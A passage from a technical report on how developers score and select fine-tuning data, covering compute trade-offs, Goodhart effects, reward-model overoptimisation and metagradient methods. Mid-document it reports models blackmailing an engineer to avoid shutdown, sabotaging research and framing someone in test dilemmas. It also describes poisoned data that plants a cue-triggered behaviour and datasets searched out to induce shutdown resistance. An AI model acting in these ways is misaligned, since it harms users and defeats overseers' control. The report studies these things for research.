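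The paper's formula puts the compute for RDS+ at $4N$, which is equivalent to two forward passes and is a third of the compute for full training. With a single pass, the share would be a sixth. Using the paper's figure, selecting 326,000 of the 5.8 million examples and training on them takes 0.33 + 0.06 = 0.39 of the compute for full training. The resulting model did about as well as one trained on the whole pool, so selection saved about 60% of the compute here.

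Beating a random subset at equal compute is harder. Scoring the pool with RDS+ takes as much compute as training on about 1.9 million random examples, so a fair comparison for 10,000 selected examples would be a random subset almost 200 times larger. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was worth its extra compute only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. For a given number of examples, selection improves a model most when that number is small, but that is also when the compute needed to score a large pool is hardest to justify.

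Diddee and Ippolito estimated costs in dollars, based on a rented server with eight GPUs. Their figures for selection exclude the cost of training on the selected data.

| Dataset | Training on everything | AlpaGasus | DEITA | Instruction-Following Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | 5 | 4 | 10 | 32 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 16 | 13 | 34 | 111 |
| FLAN (88,000) | 29 | 21 | 57 | 188 |
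| Evol (about 200,000) | 216 | 50 | 130 | 427 |

DEITA, the method that most reliably beat random selection, took about twice as long as full training on three of the four datasets. More elaborate methods can be far slower. Xia, Yu and colleagues gave up on one that would have taken over 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

Scoring with a smaller model is the most promising way to reduce the compute that selection requires. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) found that many powerful selection methods were almost never the best use of a compute budget. Selection by perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) became worthwhile only when the model being trained was about five times larger than the scoring model. For gradient-based selection, it had to be about ten times larger.

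Nayak and colleagues also used models with 135 million parameters to select data for Llama 2 7B. With two of these models, the selected data matched or beat random subsets on all five tasks, and sometimes beat data selected using Llama itself. LESS scoring with a model that size would take about 3% as much compute as full training, instead of 150%. But data selected with Pythia-160M, which is about the same size, did no better than random subsets on several tasks. Nayak and colleagues found no clear rule for choosing a good small model.

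Scoring can also be worthwhile for reasons other than saving compute. For instance, a developer may need to exclude data that teaches an unwanted behaviour.

### When more compute makes filtering unnecessary

The value of selection also depends on how much compute the developer has for training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this in pretraining in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, making repeated passes over the data until the results levelled off or the compute ran out.

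The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was limited but the best when there was enough of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on it than on any filtered version, though a model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do so. Larger models even benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

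The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text grows quickly with the size of the pool. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook one of the strongest filters after about one pass over 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes over 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and predict a crossover at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. That is a long extrapolation, since Common Crawl is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample.

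The results suggest that filters help mainly by directing limited compute to the most useful text. The two studies of large instruction pools partly support this. In the 2024 results for OpenHermes and WildChat, training on the whole pool beat nearly every subset of 10,000. However, training on more than a million examples selected with RDS+ worked better than training on all 5.8 million.

There is good reason not to apply the pretraining result to preference data. Mohri and colleagues expect wrong information to do lasting harm, but they argue that web text contains relatively little of it. In a small check of four exam subjects, pages that supported the right answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. A preference dataset, however, can contain many pairs that teach the opposite of what the developer wants, and more training on those pairs would strengthen the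 unwanted behaviour.

### When selection helps

Suppose that 2% of a pool of 200,000 examples are worked mathematics problems, and the target task is mathematics. A random subset of 500 contains about 10 of them, while a perfect selector finds 500. With a budget of 10,000, the random subset contains about 200, and the selector finds all 4,000 in the pool. If a few hundred are enough to teach most of what the pool can teach about mathematics, the selector has a large advantage at 500 examples and a small one at 10,000. If the target were general helpfulness and 60% of the pool were relevant, a random 500 would contain about 300 relevant examples.

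Selected subsets did best with small budgets, specific target tasks and pools that contained a lot of irrelevant data, which accounts for much of the disagreement between studies. The 2024 study of OpenHermes and WildChat had no specific target, and most methods failed to beat random selection. The pool of 5.8 million examples was unbalanced and of mixed quality, and a good selector raised scores on specific tasks by nearly ten points.

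*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) provides a more direct test because it varies how closely the pool resembles the target. Selecting 8,192 examples with its method improved test loss more than random selection did. The gain was small when the pool and target data came from the same dataset, as expected if random examples are already close to the target. Improvements in loss may not carry over to task performance.

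Selection can also help when a pool has many poor examples. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) used Alpaca, a dataset written by a language model. Random subsets of 1% to 15% always trained worse models than the full dataset, while the subsets chosen by the paper's method trained better ones. Selection can also work well on examples that combine images and text. In *Data-DPO* (2026), selected subsets of 5% to 15% beat random ones by 7.3 to 8.9 points on an index of relative performance.

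For preference pairs, the results depend on where the pairs come from. Several margin-based rules beat random selection on fixed datasets with noisy labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the responses. Its rule picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, then filters the pairs by reward margin. Random selection was a strong baseline. The model's own responses already suit its current abilities, so there may be fewer useless pairs to filter out.

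LLS fits the same pattern because a random sample of a general preference dataset has little overall effect on a trait such as sycophancy, so even a weak score can select a subset with a larger effect.

### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing selected data with random data first requires testing the model before fine-tuning. Suppose the model scores 45 before fine-tuning, 40 after training on random data and 42 after training on selected data. The selection rule has beaten random selection, but both subsets made the model worse, so the developer should not have trained on either.

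Comparing selected data with random data requires several random subsets and repeated runs on the selected data. When Qwen2 was trained on the five random subsets of OpenHermes, its average scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If results for selected data vary as much, the difference between one selected run and one random run has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so a two-point lead could be luck.

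A model trained on the full pool is a useful extra comparison, but it cannot replace the random baseline, which is needed to tell how much of any gain comes from the score. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on 10% of the data beat full-data models on nearly every test, and takes this as a sign of redundancy and noise in the full set. But Diddee and Ippolito found that random subsets often beat the full dataset too. They had not tuned the training settings for the full dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

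Even a clear win over random selection doesn't show why the selected data was better. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* points out that the rule may have removed near-duplicates or chosen higher-quality or more relevant examples. A developer would need further baselines to distinguish these explanations, such as a random subset of the pool with near-duplicates removed.

Finally, the selection rule and the random baseline should get the same total compute. If the rule uses some of its compute for scoring, the baseline should be able to use that amount for more examples or more passes. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) builds compute into the selection problem by fixing the number of training steps and choosing both which examples to use and how many. A small, excellent subset may work best for a short run but poorly for a long one, in which the model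 would see each example many times.

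## Why does selecting on a score make the score overstate the effect?

Even when a selection rule beats random selection, the selected examples usually help less than their scores predict. An example can score highly because it would help or because an error raised its score, and a rule that keeps the top scorers selects both kinds.

### True effect plus error

An example's score can be written as $s = t + e$, where $t$ is its true effect on the target behaviour and $e$ is the error. Suppose $t$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed across the candidate pool, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the errors average zero, the scores are right on average across the whole pool. But the top 1% of examples by score have a mean score of 3.77 and a mean true effect of only 1.88, so half of their mean score is error.

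For normal distributions with a mean of 0, the expected true effect of an example with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

The fraction is 1/2 when the variances are equal and 1/4 when the error variance is 3.

| Error variance | Mean score of the top 1% | Mean true effect of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 3.77 | 1.88 |
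| 3 | 5.33 | 1.33 |

With a noisier score, the top-scoring examples therefore have higher scores but smaller true effects, so a developer can't judge a score by how high its top values are. Even the noisiest score in the table is still far better than random choice, which gives a mean true effect of 0. Selecting a smaller fraction of the data also helps under these assumptions. With an error variance of 1, the mean true effect is 1.24 for the top 10% and 1.88 for the top 1%.

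The fraction in the formula equals the square of the correlation between score and true effect. The compressed gradient score in *LoRIF* had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with measured leave-one-out effects. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, only about 16% of a high score reflects the true effect. The top 1% by score would still have a mean true effect about 1.07 standard deviations above the pool's average.

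The same problem arises when a developer uses scores to remove harmful data. If $s$ estimates harm and the developer drops the highest-scoring 10%, the remaining examples have a mean score of −0.28 but a mean true harm of −0.14. The filter makes the data safer, but it lowers mean harm by only half as much as it lowers the mean score.

### Errors with heavy tails

Under a normal distribution, very large errors almost never occur. Suppose instead that a fault in the scoring software adds 10 to the scores of 100 random examples in a pool of 100,000, and that the other variances are still 1. Selecting the 1,000 highest-scoring examples takes in the faulty ones along with about 900 others, and the mean true effect is about 1.7. If the rule is tightened to select only the top 100, almost all of them are faulty and the mean true effect falls close to 0.

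This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out when the law holds by treating the measure as the goal plus an independent error and examining how the measure and goal correlate among the top values. With normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. With exponentially distributed errors and a goal between 0 and 1, stricter selection eventually stops making any difference, which the paper calls a weak Goodhart's law. In the strong version, the correlation turns negative.

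The strong version can occur when errors follow a power law, so that an error above a high threshold is likely to be far above it. For one such distribution, errors above a size $x$ average $x + x/1.5$. Suppose the cut-off is a score of 4. An example with a true effect of 1 needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and such examples that pass have an average score of 4 + 3/1.5 = 6. An example with no true effect needs an error of at least 4, and those that pass have an average score of 4 + 4/1.5 = 6.67. Among the selected examples, the useless ones therefore rank higher on average.

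As selection gets stricter in this model, the mean true effect rises, peaks and then falls back to the pool's average. Because the errors are independent of the true effects, the mean doesn't fall below that average. If the most harmful examples also have the most erratic scores, it can. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the expected value of the goal falls without limit, even though the measure is right on average at every level of the goal.

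They also suggest a severe rule of thumb. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, it may be counterproductive to keep less than the top 14%, and keeping the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. Practical data-selection scores have far lower correlations. But the rule reflects cases where the goal has a limit and the errors don't. When the goal also has a heavy tail, it may start to decline only under much stricter selection. In one of their examples, the decline started at about the top one in four million, and it need not happen at all if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's.

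A developer therefore needs to know what causes the largest errors. When the score is a gradient dot product, the largest errors may come from very short responses, whose gradients are unusually large. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, which limits the size of the errors.

Some errors in a score do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a measure that equals the true reward plus a constant, which makes every value wrong but leaves the ranking correct.

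### The measured decline in reward models

The clearest measurements of this effect come from reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimised responses to score highly on the proxies. One method was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Keeping the top 1% of a data pool is about as strict as best-of-100.

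The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d^2$ is the KL divergence between the selected responses and the model's ordinary ones. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and further selection lowers it. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000.

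Normal, independent errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, since they would only make it rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

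In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached with any amount of selection.

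This peak grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the peak were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation and one using $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth proportional to $M$ fitted far worse. The peak still grew slowly when added noise changed about a third of the labels.

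Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among independent normal variables using noisy feedback, which is close to the model of true effect plus error. They conclude that how strongly to optimise should depend on how much preference data the proxy has learned from. By analogy, a developer with a rough score should keep a larger share of the pool than one with an accurate score.

The four main sources of error in data selection are a target set that is too small, a target set that leaves out part of the behaviour, changes in the model during training, and interactions between examples.

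### A small target set

When there are only a few target examples, their average gradient partly reflects features they share by chance, such as a phrase or a layout.

Suppose the target behaviour's true gradient is (1, 0), but a small target set gives an average of (1, 0.5). A candidate with gradient (1, 0) has a true effect of 1 and a score of 1. A candidate with gradient (0.4, 1.6) has a true effect of 0.4 but a score of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so it ranks higher. The same error inflates the score of every other candidate whose gradient has a positive second component.

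Because candidates share this error, it doesn't average out over a large selected subset. The rule fills the budget with examples that match chance features of the target set, and the trained model overfits that set. Its loss on the few target examples then falls further than its loss on new examples of the same task.

More target examples reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. If the examples are independent, the typical error in their average gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ examples, so going from 5 to 20 halves it. *TRIM* (2025), which selects data by comparing token patterns instead of gradients, shows a similar levelling off. It chose 5% of an instruction pool to train Llama-2-7B for GSM8K:

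| Target examples | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 29.5 |
| 20 | 30.3 |
| 50 | 29.8 |
| 100 | 30.2 |

Twenty examples were enough here, but GSM8K problems are much alike. A varied behaviour such as honesty would probably need more.

### A target set that misses part of the behaviour

Adding target examples doesn't help if they are all of one kind and the behaviour is broader, because the score only becomes a more precise estimate of the effect on that kind of example.

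*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's safety training. Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas they had generated, in which the assistant declined the unethical option. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%.

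They then generated responses with extra instructions, most of which encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it can stop the test from detecting a problem without removing much of the problem.

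A dataset of 3 million tokens, about a tenth of the size, matched the improvement on the tests and did better on a wider alignment assessment. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant isn't in danger of being shut down and has no tools that could do harm. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers did not have Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

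Kutasov and colleagues wrote their data instead of selecting it with a score, so this is only indirect evidence about selection. But if a developer had used the dilemmas as a target set, most similarity scores would probably have ranked the test-like transcripts above the advice conversations. A model trained on the selected data would have done well on the tests, and the developer would have had no reason to suspect that better data existed.

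### Scores that go stale

An example may score highly because it teaches something the model hasn't yet learned. If the model learns it from other examples during training, the old score overstates the example's effect.

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, measured how quickly LESS-style scores go out of date. They computed gradients for 10,000 candidates at step 80 of a warm-up run and compared the scores with a full recomputation at step 120. Across seven combinations of model, pool and target task, the rank correlation between old and new scores ranged from 0.952 to 0.991. Yet the top 10% by the old scores missed 10% to 22% of the examples selected using the new scores.

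Old and new scores can correlate well across the whole pool and still select different examples, because selection depends on a narrow band around the cut-off, where small changes in score move many examples in or out. In one setting, the share of the right examples that the old scores missed rose from 14% after 40 steps to 31% after 240. Scores from early in training went out of date faster. After 80 further steps, scores from step 40 missed 40% of the right examples, while scores from step 80 missed 26%.

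Scores change more slowly near the end of a long run. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scored examples by how they contributed to a model's final parameters after 143,000 steps. Using the parameters from step 140,000 instead left the ranking almost unchanged (correlation 0.997), but using parameters from much earlier steps changed it markedly.

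### Examples that interact

Adding up scores ignores overlap between examples, so it overstates the effect of near-duplicates. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, currently 0, the target loss is $(\theta - 3)^2/2$, and training on each copy of an example raises $\theta$ by 1. The first-order score predicts that each copy lowers the loss by 3, so six copies should lower it by 18. In fact, the first three copies lower it by 4.5, to zero, and the next three overshoot and raise it back to 4.5.

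*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by including the curvature of the target loss. If $u_i$ is the estimated parameter shift associated with example $i$, its formula has a term $u_i^\top H_f u_j$ for every pair of selected examples, where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the target loss. The term is large when two examples change the target in the same way. The method picks one example at a time and penalises each candidate for overlapping with those already chosen.

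Llama-3.1-8B was trained separately for each of seven tasks, each time on a selected 5% of the LESS pool. Selecting by ordinary influence scores gave an average of 57.3, well below the 63.0 for random selection, while adding the pairwise term raised the average to 66.9. On GSM8K, ordinary influence scores gave 19.4, random selection 46.8, and the version with the pairwise term 52.7. Each figure is an average over five runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the correction covers only pairs, and two methods based on text similarity still did better on GSM8K, at about 58.

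Interactions can also make a score too low. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data, which are examples meant to plant an unwanted behaviour. In several experiments, the poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but a strong effect once the researchers added clean data. In one case, the share of responses showing the behaviour rose from 0% to 72%, but only when the prompt contained a particular cue. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce the behaviour.

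The proposed explanation is that a model can't tell which of two features goes with a behaviour if the features always appear together, and other data can separate them. This explanation is incomplete, because enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without clean data. The language-model experiments used only two small models and deliberately constructed datasets.

Clarke and colleagues show that testing a suspicious subset by itself does not establish that it is safe. A developer could score the poisoned examples, find almost no effect, keep them, and then add the clean data that makes them harmful.

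### Shrinking the scores

The simplest correction is to multiply each score by the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real effects. A developer can estimate that fraction by splitting the target set in two and scoring the pool with each half. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent and equally large, the fraction equals the correlation between the two sets. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that about half of a high score reflects a real effect.

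Multiplying every score by the same fraction makes the prediction more accurate but leaves the selection unchanged. Shrinking the scores changes the selection only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, suppose true effects have a variance of 1, candidate A scores 4 with an error variance of 3, and candidate B scores 3 with an error variance of 1. A's score shrinks to 1 and B's to 1.5, so B is the better choice.

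The method misses any error that both halves share. Both may leave out the same part of the behaviour, and both use the same candidate gradients, which may be stale. A constant fraction is also wrong for heavy-tailed errors, where the highest scores may be the least reliable. Capping extreme scores can help in that case. So can excluding them, as the truncated influence function does.

### Splitting the target set

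A developer can also select examples with one half of the target set and use the other half to estimate how much they will help. The second half played no part in the selection, so its errors don't favour the chosen examples. *Train on Validation (ToV)* similarly measures the trained model's loss on test examples from the target distribution that were not used for selection.

Selecting with only half the target set makes the selection noisier. Suppose the full set gives an error variance of 1, all of it due to the set's small size, so that each half gives a variance of 2. The top 1% of examples by the first half's scores then average 4.62 on those scores. The second half's scores for the same examples average 1.54, which is also their mean true effect. Selecting with the full set would have raised the mean true effect to 1.88, but without an independent check on the result.

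Splitting a target set doesn't broaden what it covers. If Anthropic's researchers had divided their test-like dilemmas into two halves, a model trained to do well on one would probably have done well on the other, and the audits would still have found no improvement. Scoring with a split also estimates each example's effect separately, so it can't measure how examples interact.

### Rescoring during training

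Recomputing scores as the model changes removes much of the error caused by outdated scores. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) suggests doing this periodically during pretraining, where gradients may shift too much for a single selection to be enough.

Rescoring the whole pool takes a lot of compute and may be unnecessary. Su and colleagues recomputed gradients only for the 30% of candidates with the highest old scores. This recovered the exact top 10% in all seven settings and made the gradient stage about 3.5 times faster. Comparing the old and new scores on the recomputed examples also helps detect when the old scores have become unreliable.

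New scores also contain errors, so selecting on them again favours examples whose scores are too high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reach a similar conclusion about retraining a reward model during reinforcement learning. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that $k$ rounds of retraining raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to $\log k$. Retraining does this by reducing the term that makes the gold score level off and fall. It doesn't change the part of the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score that comes from ordinary random error.

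Rescoring also does not correct for interactions. When Su and colleagues recomputed every score and trained on the top 10%, the model scored 26.3% on GSM8K, compared with 38.9% for random data. Retraining on an identical subset moved the result by up to 8.9 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. With the same scores but quotas for data source and prompt length, accuracy was 55.3%.

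## What happens when the selection rule is itself tuned, learned or searched for?

A developer who sees quotas help as much as they did for Su and colleagues will want to try other quotas, thresholds and scores and keep whichever works best. The developer is then optimising the selection rule itself, and chance can make a rule look better than it is, just as it can raise the score of a single example. This risk grows with the number of rules the developer tries and the number of settings each rule has.

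### The two-level problem

Tuning a rule involves two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model on the data that the rule selects. The outer loop measures the trained model and changes the rule to improve the measurement. If $\eta$ stands for all the settings of the rule, the problem is

$$\min_\eta \; V\big(\theta(\eta)\big), \qquad \theta(\eta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i(\eta)\,\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

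Here $w_i(\eta)$ is the weight the rule gives example $z_i$, and is 0 if the rule drops the example. $V$ is the outer loop's measurement, often the loss on a target set.

A toy model has one parameter $\theta$, and its loss on an example with value $z$ is $(\theta - z)^2/2$. Training then sets $\theta$ to the weighted average of the examples. The pool holds three examples with values 1, 2 and 3, so equal weights give $\theta = 2$. Suppose examples of the target behaviour have mean 2 and variance 1, so that 2 is also the best setting for that behaviour. The developer has only two target examples, whose values happen to be 2.5 and 3.5.

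With equal weights, the average target loss is 0.625. The outer loop can lower it to 0.125 by dropping the examples with values 1 and 2, which moves $\theta$ to 3. But this raises the expected loss on new examples of the behaviour from 0.5 to 1. The outer loop adjusted three weights using only two target examples, so it fitted the chance error in those two.

### Tuning a threshold or a scaling factor

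The mildest form of optimisation is to try a few values of one setting and keep the best. Suppose every threshold produces a model with a true accuracy of 50%, and the developer tests each model on 200 questions. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of five thresholds will score about 54% on average and the best of 150 about 59%. On fresh questions, both will score about 50%. Wang and colleagues risked inflating their result in this way when they tried several scaling factors for Data2Behavior and reported the best one.

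Tuning one setting is fairly safe if the test is large and the developer checks the choice elsewhere. To decide how much of a pretraining dataset to discard, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, tried five fractions between 10% and 90% on a model with 50 million parameters and chose the one with the lowest validation loss. For each of three datasets, the same fraction was also best for models with up to a billion parameters. If the choice had reflected only chance, it would probably have changed with model size.

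### Changing the data with metagradients

Trial and error can set one threshold but not a separate weight for each of 270,000 examples. The outer loop can instead use the metagradient, as MAGIC does, which consists of the derivatives of the final loss with respect to the example weights. In the three-example case, the metagradient of the target loss is +1/3 for the example with value 1, 0 for value 2 and −1/3 for value 3, so the outer loop lowers the weight of the first example and raises the weight of the third.

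Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, use the metagradient to improve a dataset over several rounds. They start with a random selection and train a model on it. They then compute $g_i$, the estimated change in target loss from adding a little more of example $i$. If $c_i$ is the number of copies of that example in the dataset, the update is

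$$c_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; c_i - \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\big),$$

which adds a copy if the example seems to help and removes one if it seems to harm. They apply the update to a random share of the examples and train again.

Computing a metagradient by differentiating through a training run requires visiting the steps in reverse order, and storing the model at every step would take far too much space. The REPLAY algorithm keeps a few saved states and reruns parts of training to recover the others. For a run of 1,000 steps, one version would hold about 20 states at a time and repeat the equivalent of ten training runs. Ordinary training settings also often produce infinite metagradients, so the researchers first looked for settings under which the result changes smoothly with the data.

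They tested the method on the data pool from LESS, with Gemma-2B as the model:

| | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Target examples for the outer loop | 57 | 23 |
| Validation examples | 228 | 46 |
| Test questions | 18,721 | 920 |
| Accuracy with the whole pool (%) | 41.2 | 35.2 |
| Accuracy with LESS (%) | 41.8 | 35.2 |
| Accuracy with metagradient descent (%) | 42.5 | 36.7 |

The test questions were not used in the optimisation, so the gains do not come only from fitting the target set. But the gains are small, and the one on BBH is about equal to the standard error of a score on 920 questions. The comparison also has no random baseline.

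The outer loop adjusted 270,679 counts to lower the loss on 57 or 23 target examples, and it overfit. The gap between target loss and validation loss widened over successive rounds. Engstrom and colleagues reduced the overfitting by using only part of the target set in each round and by using the validation examples to choose when to stop. They found even this choice difficult because the validation sets were so small.

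The method did much better with large target sets. On DataComp, a competition to select training data for a model that matches images with text, many of the target sets had thousands of examples, and the method beat the previous best by about as much as that one had beaten training without any filter. The target sets came from the same tasks as the final tests, so the result shows that the gains extended to new examples of those tasks but is little evidence about other tasks.

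### A network that scores any text

Metagradient descent learns a count for each example, which is useless for an example outside the pool. Calian and colleagues instead train a network, the DataRater, that can score any text. The score $\phi(x)$ sets the weight of text $x$ in a training batch $\mathcal{B}$:

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{\phi(x)}}{\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{B}} e^{\phi(x')}}.$$

In a batch of three texts with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The inner loop trains eight language models, each with 400 million parameters, on these weighted batches. The outer loop measures their loss on other text from the same dataset and differentiates back through the last two training steps to adjust the DataRater. Differentiating through up to eight steps gave similar results, but the method can't detect text whose benefit appears only much later.

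The researchers then filtered each dataset with its own DataRater and trained new models from scratch. Across seven measures, four model sizes and three datasets, filtering improved 73 of the 84 results compared with training on unfiltered text. Five of the measures were question-answering benchmarks that the outer loop had never used, although results on these varied more than the loss did. The 84 results share datasets and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 84 independent tests.

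Filtering helped most on the Pile, a large, loosely filtered collection, where the best rule discarded 75% of the text. On C4, which was already thoroughly cleaned, the best rule discarded 10%. The average gain was small there, and some scores fell. For a billion-parameter model, filtering saved up to 46.6% of the training compute. Training the DataRater took 58.4% of the compute needed for one such model, so a developer would have to reuse it to save compute overall.

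Many of the texts that the DataRater scored low were clearly poor, with scanning errors or garbled characters. It also gave low scores to text in languages other than English. The outer loop measures loss on the Pile, which is over 97% English, so keeping text in other languages does little to reduce that loss, whatever the text's quality.

### Training a generator on estimated effects

An outer loop can train a generator to write whatever examples score well, whereas a selection rule can only choose from the pool. In *Learning To Simulate* (2018), an early version of this idea, a learned policy chose the settings of a simulator that produced a training dataset. The policy's reward was the validation accuracy of a model trained on that dataset. This method gives only one reward per complete training run, so learning is very slow for a language model that writes thousands of examples.

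Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, use the metagradient to give each example its own reward. Their method, dataset policy gradient, has a generator write a batch of texts and trains a target model on them with every weight $w_i$ set to 1. If $\Phi$ measures how well the trained model meets the goal, the reward for text $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1}.$$

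Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write texts like those that earned high rewards. The researchers prove that this approximates the ideal but infeasible update based on whole datasets. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but their best results used Adam.

Some of their goals were deliberately strange. They had a generator paraphrase Wikipedia articles and rewarded it for text that would produce an image in GPT-2's weights when GPT-2 trained on it. After that training, the signs of the changes in one small block of weights formed a QR code that a phone could scan. In a smaller version, the generator paraphrased articles it had not seen in training, and all 42 pixels of an image of the number 67 came out right on the second attempt.

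A more practical goal was to lower the target model's loss on short story passages in German, Spanish, French or Italian. All the source articles were in English, and the instructions did not mention other languages. During optimisation, the target model took only one training step on each batch. For the final test, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 Instruct on 10 million tokens of generated text and measured its perplexity on separate passages, where lower is better:

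| Source of training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Generator before optimisation | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Generator rewarded by a language classifier | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| Dataset policy gradient, plain gradient descent | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Dataset policy gradient, Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
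| Passages from the target dataset | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The gains held on new passages and over much longer training. They also held for the base version of Llama 3.2, which was not used in the optimisation. Its perplexity on the Spanish passages fell from 163.0 to 20.2.

With plain gradient descent and one training step, the reward reduces to the dot product of two gradients, the simplest of the influence scores. Text generated with this reward helped the model, but less than text from the Adam version, and the generator never switched to the target language. The classifier's reward measured only whether a text looked like the target language, and training on the resulting Spanish text raised perplexity well above its starting value.

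The generator also learned the target set's genre, not just its language. By the middle of training, it was turning an English article about an Armenian politician into dialogue between invented characters, and it switched to Spanish only later. The target passages were stories, so writing fiction lowered the loss, but a developer who wanted better Spanish in general might not want a dataset of fiction. Thrush and colleagues did not report tests on other kinds of Spanish text.

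A generator can also stop writing sensible text. When the goal was to shrink GPT-2's output weights, the generator's paraphrases ended up as strings of unrelated words. *Optimsyn* (2026), a related method that trains a model to write instructions for generating data, guards against this by adding a validity check to the reward. If an example passes tests of format, triviality and safety, the reward is its estimated influence. If it fails, the reward is a penalty.

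### Searching over whole datasets

The largest test of this kind of optimisation is *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), by Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley. They searched for SFT datasets of about 150 examples that change a model's behaviour in ways readers of the data would not expect. They chose eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. They wanted to build a collection on which researchers can test methods for predicting side effects.

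They measured a behaviour by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a dataset and asking it 75 to 96 questions. A judge (a language model with a written grading guide) scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. Other judges rated how much a dataset resembled ordinary training data and tried to predict the side effect of training on it.

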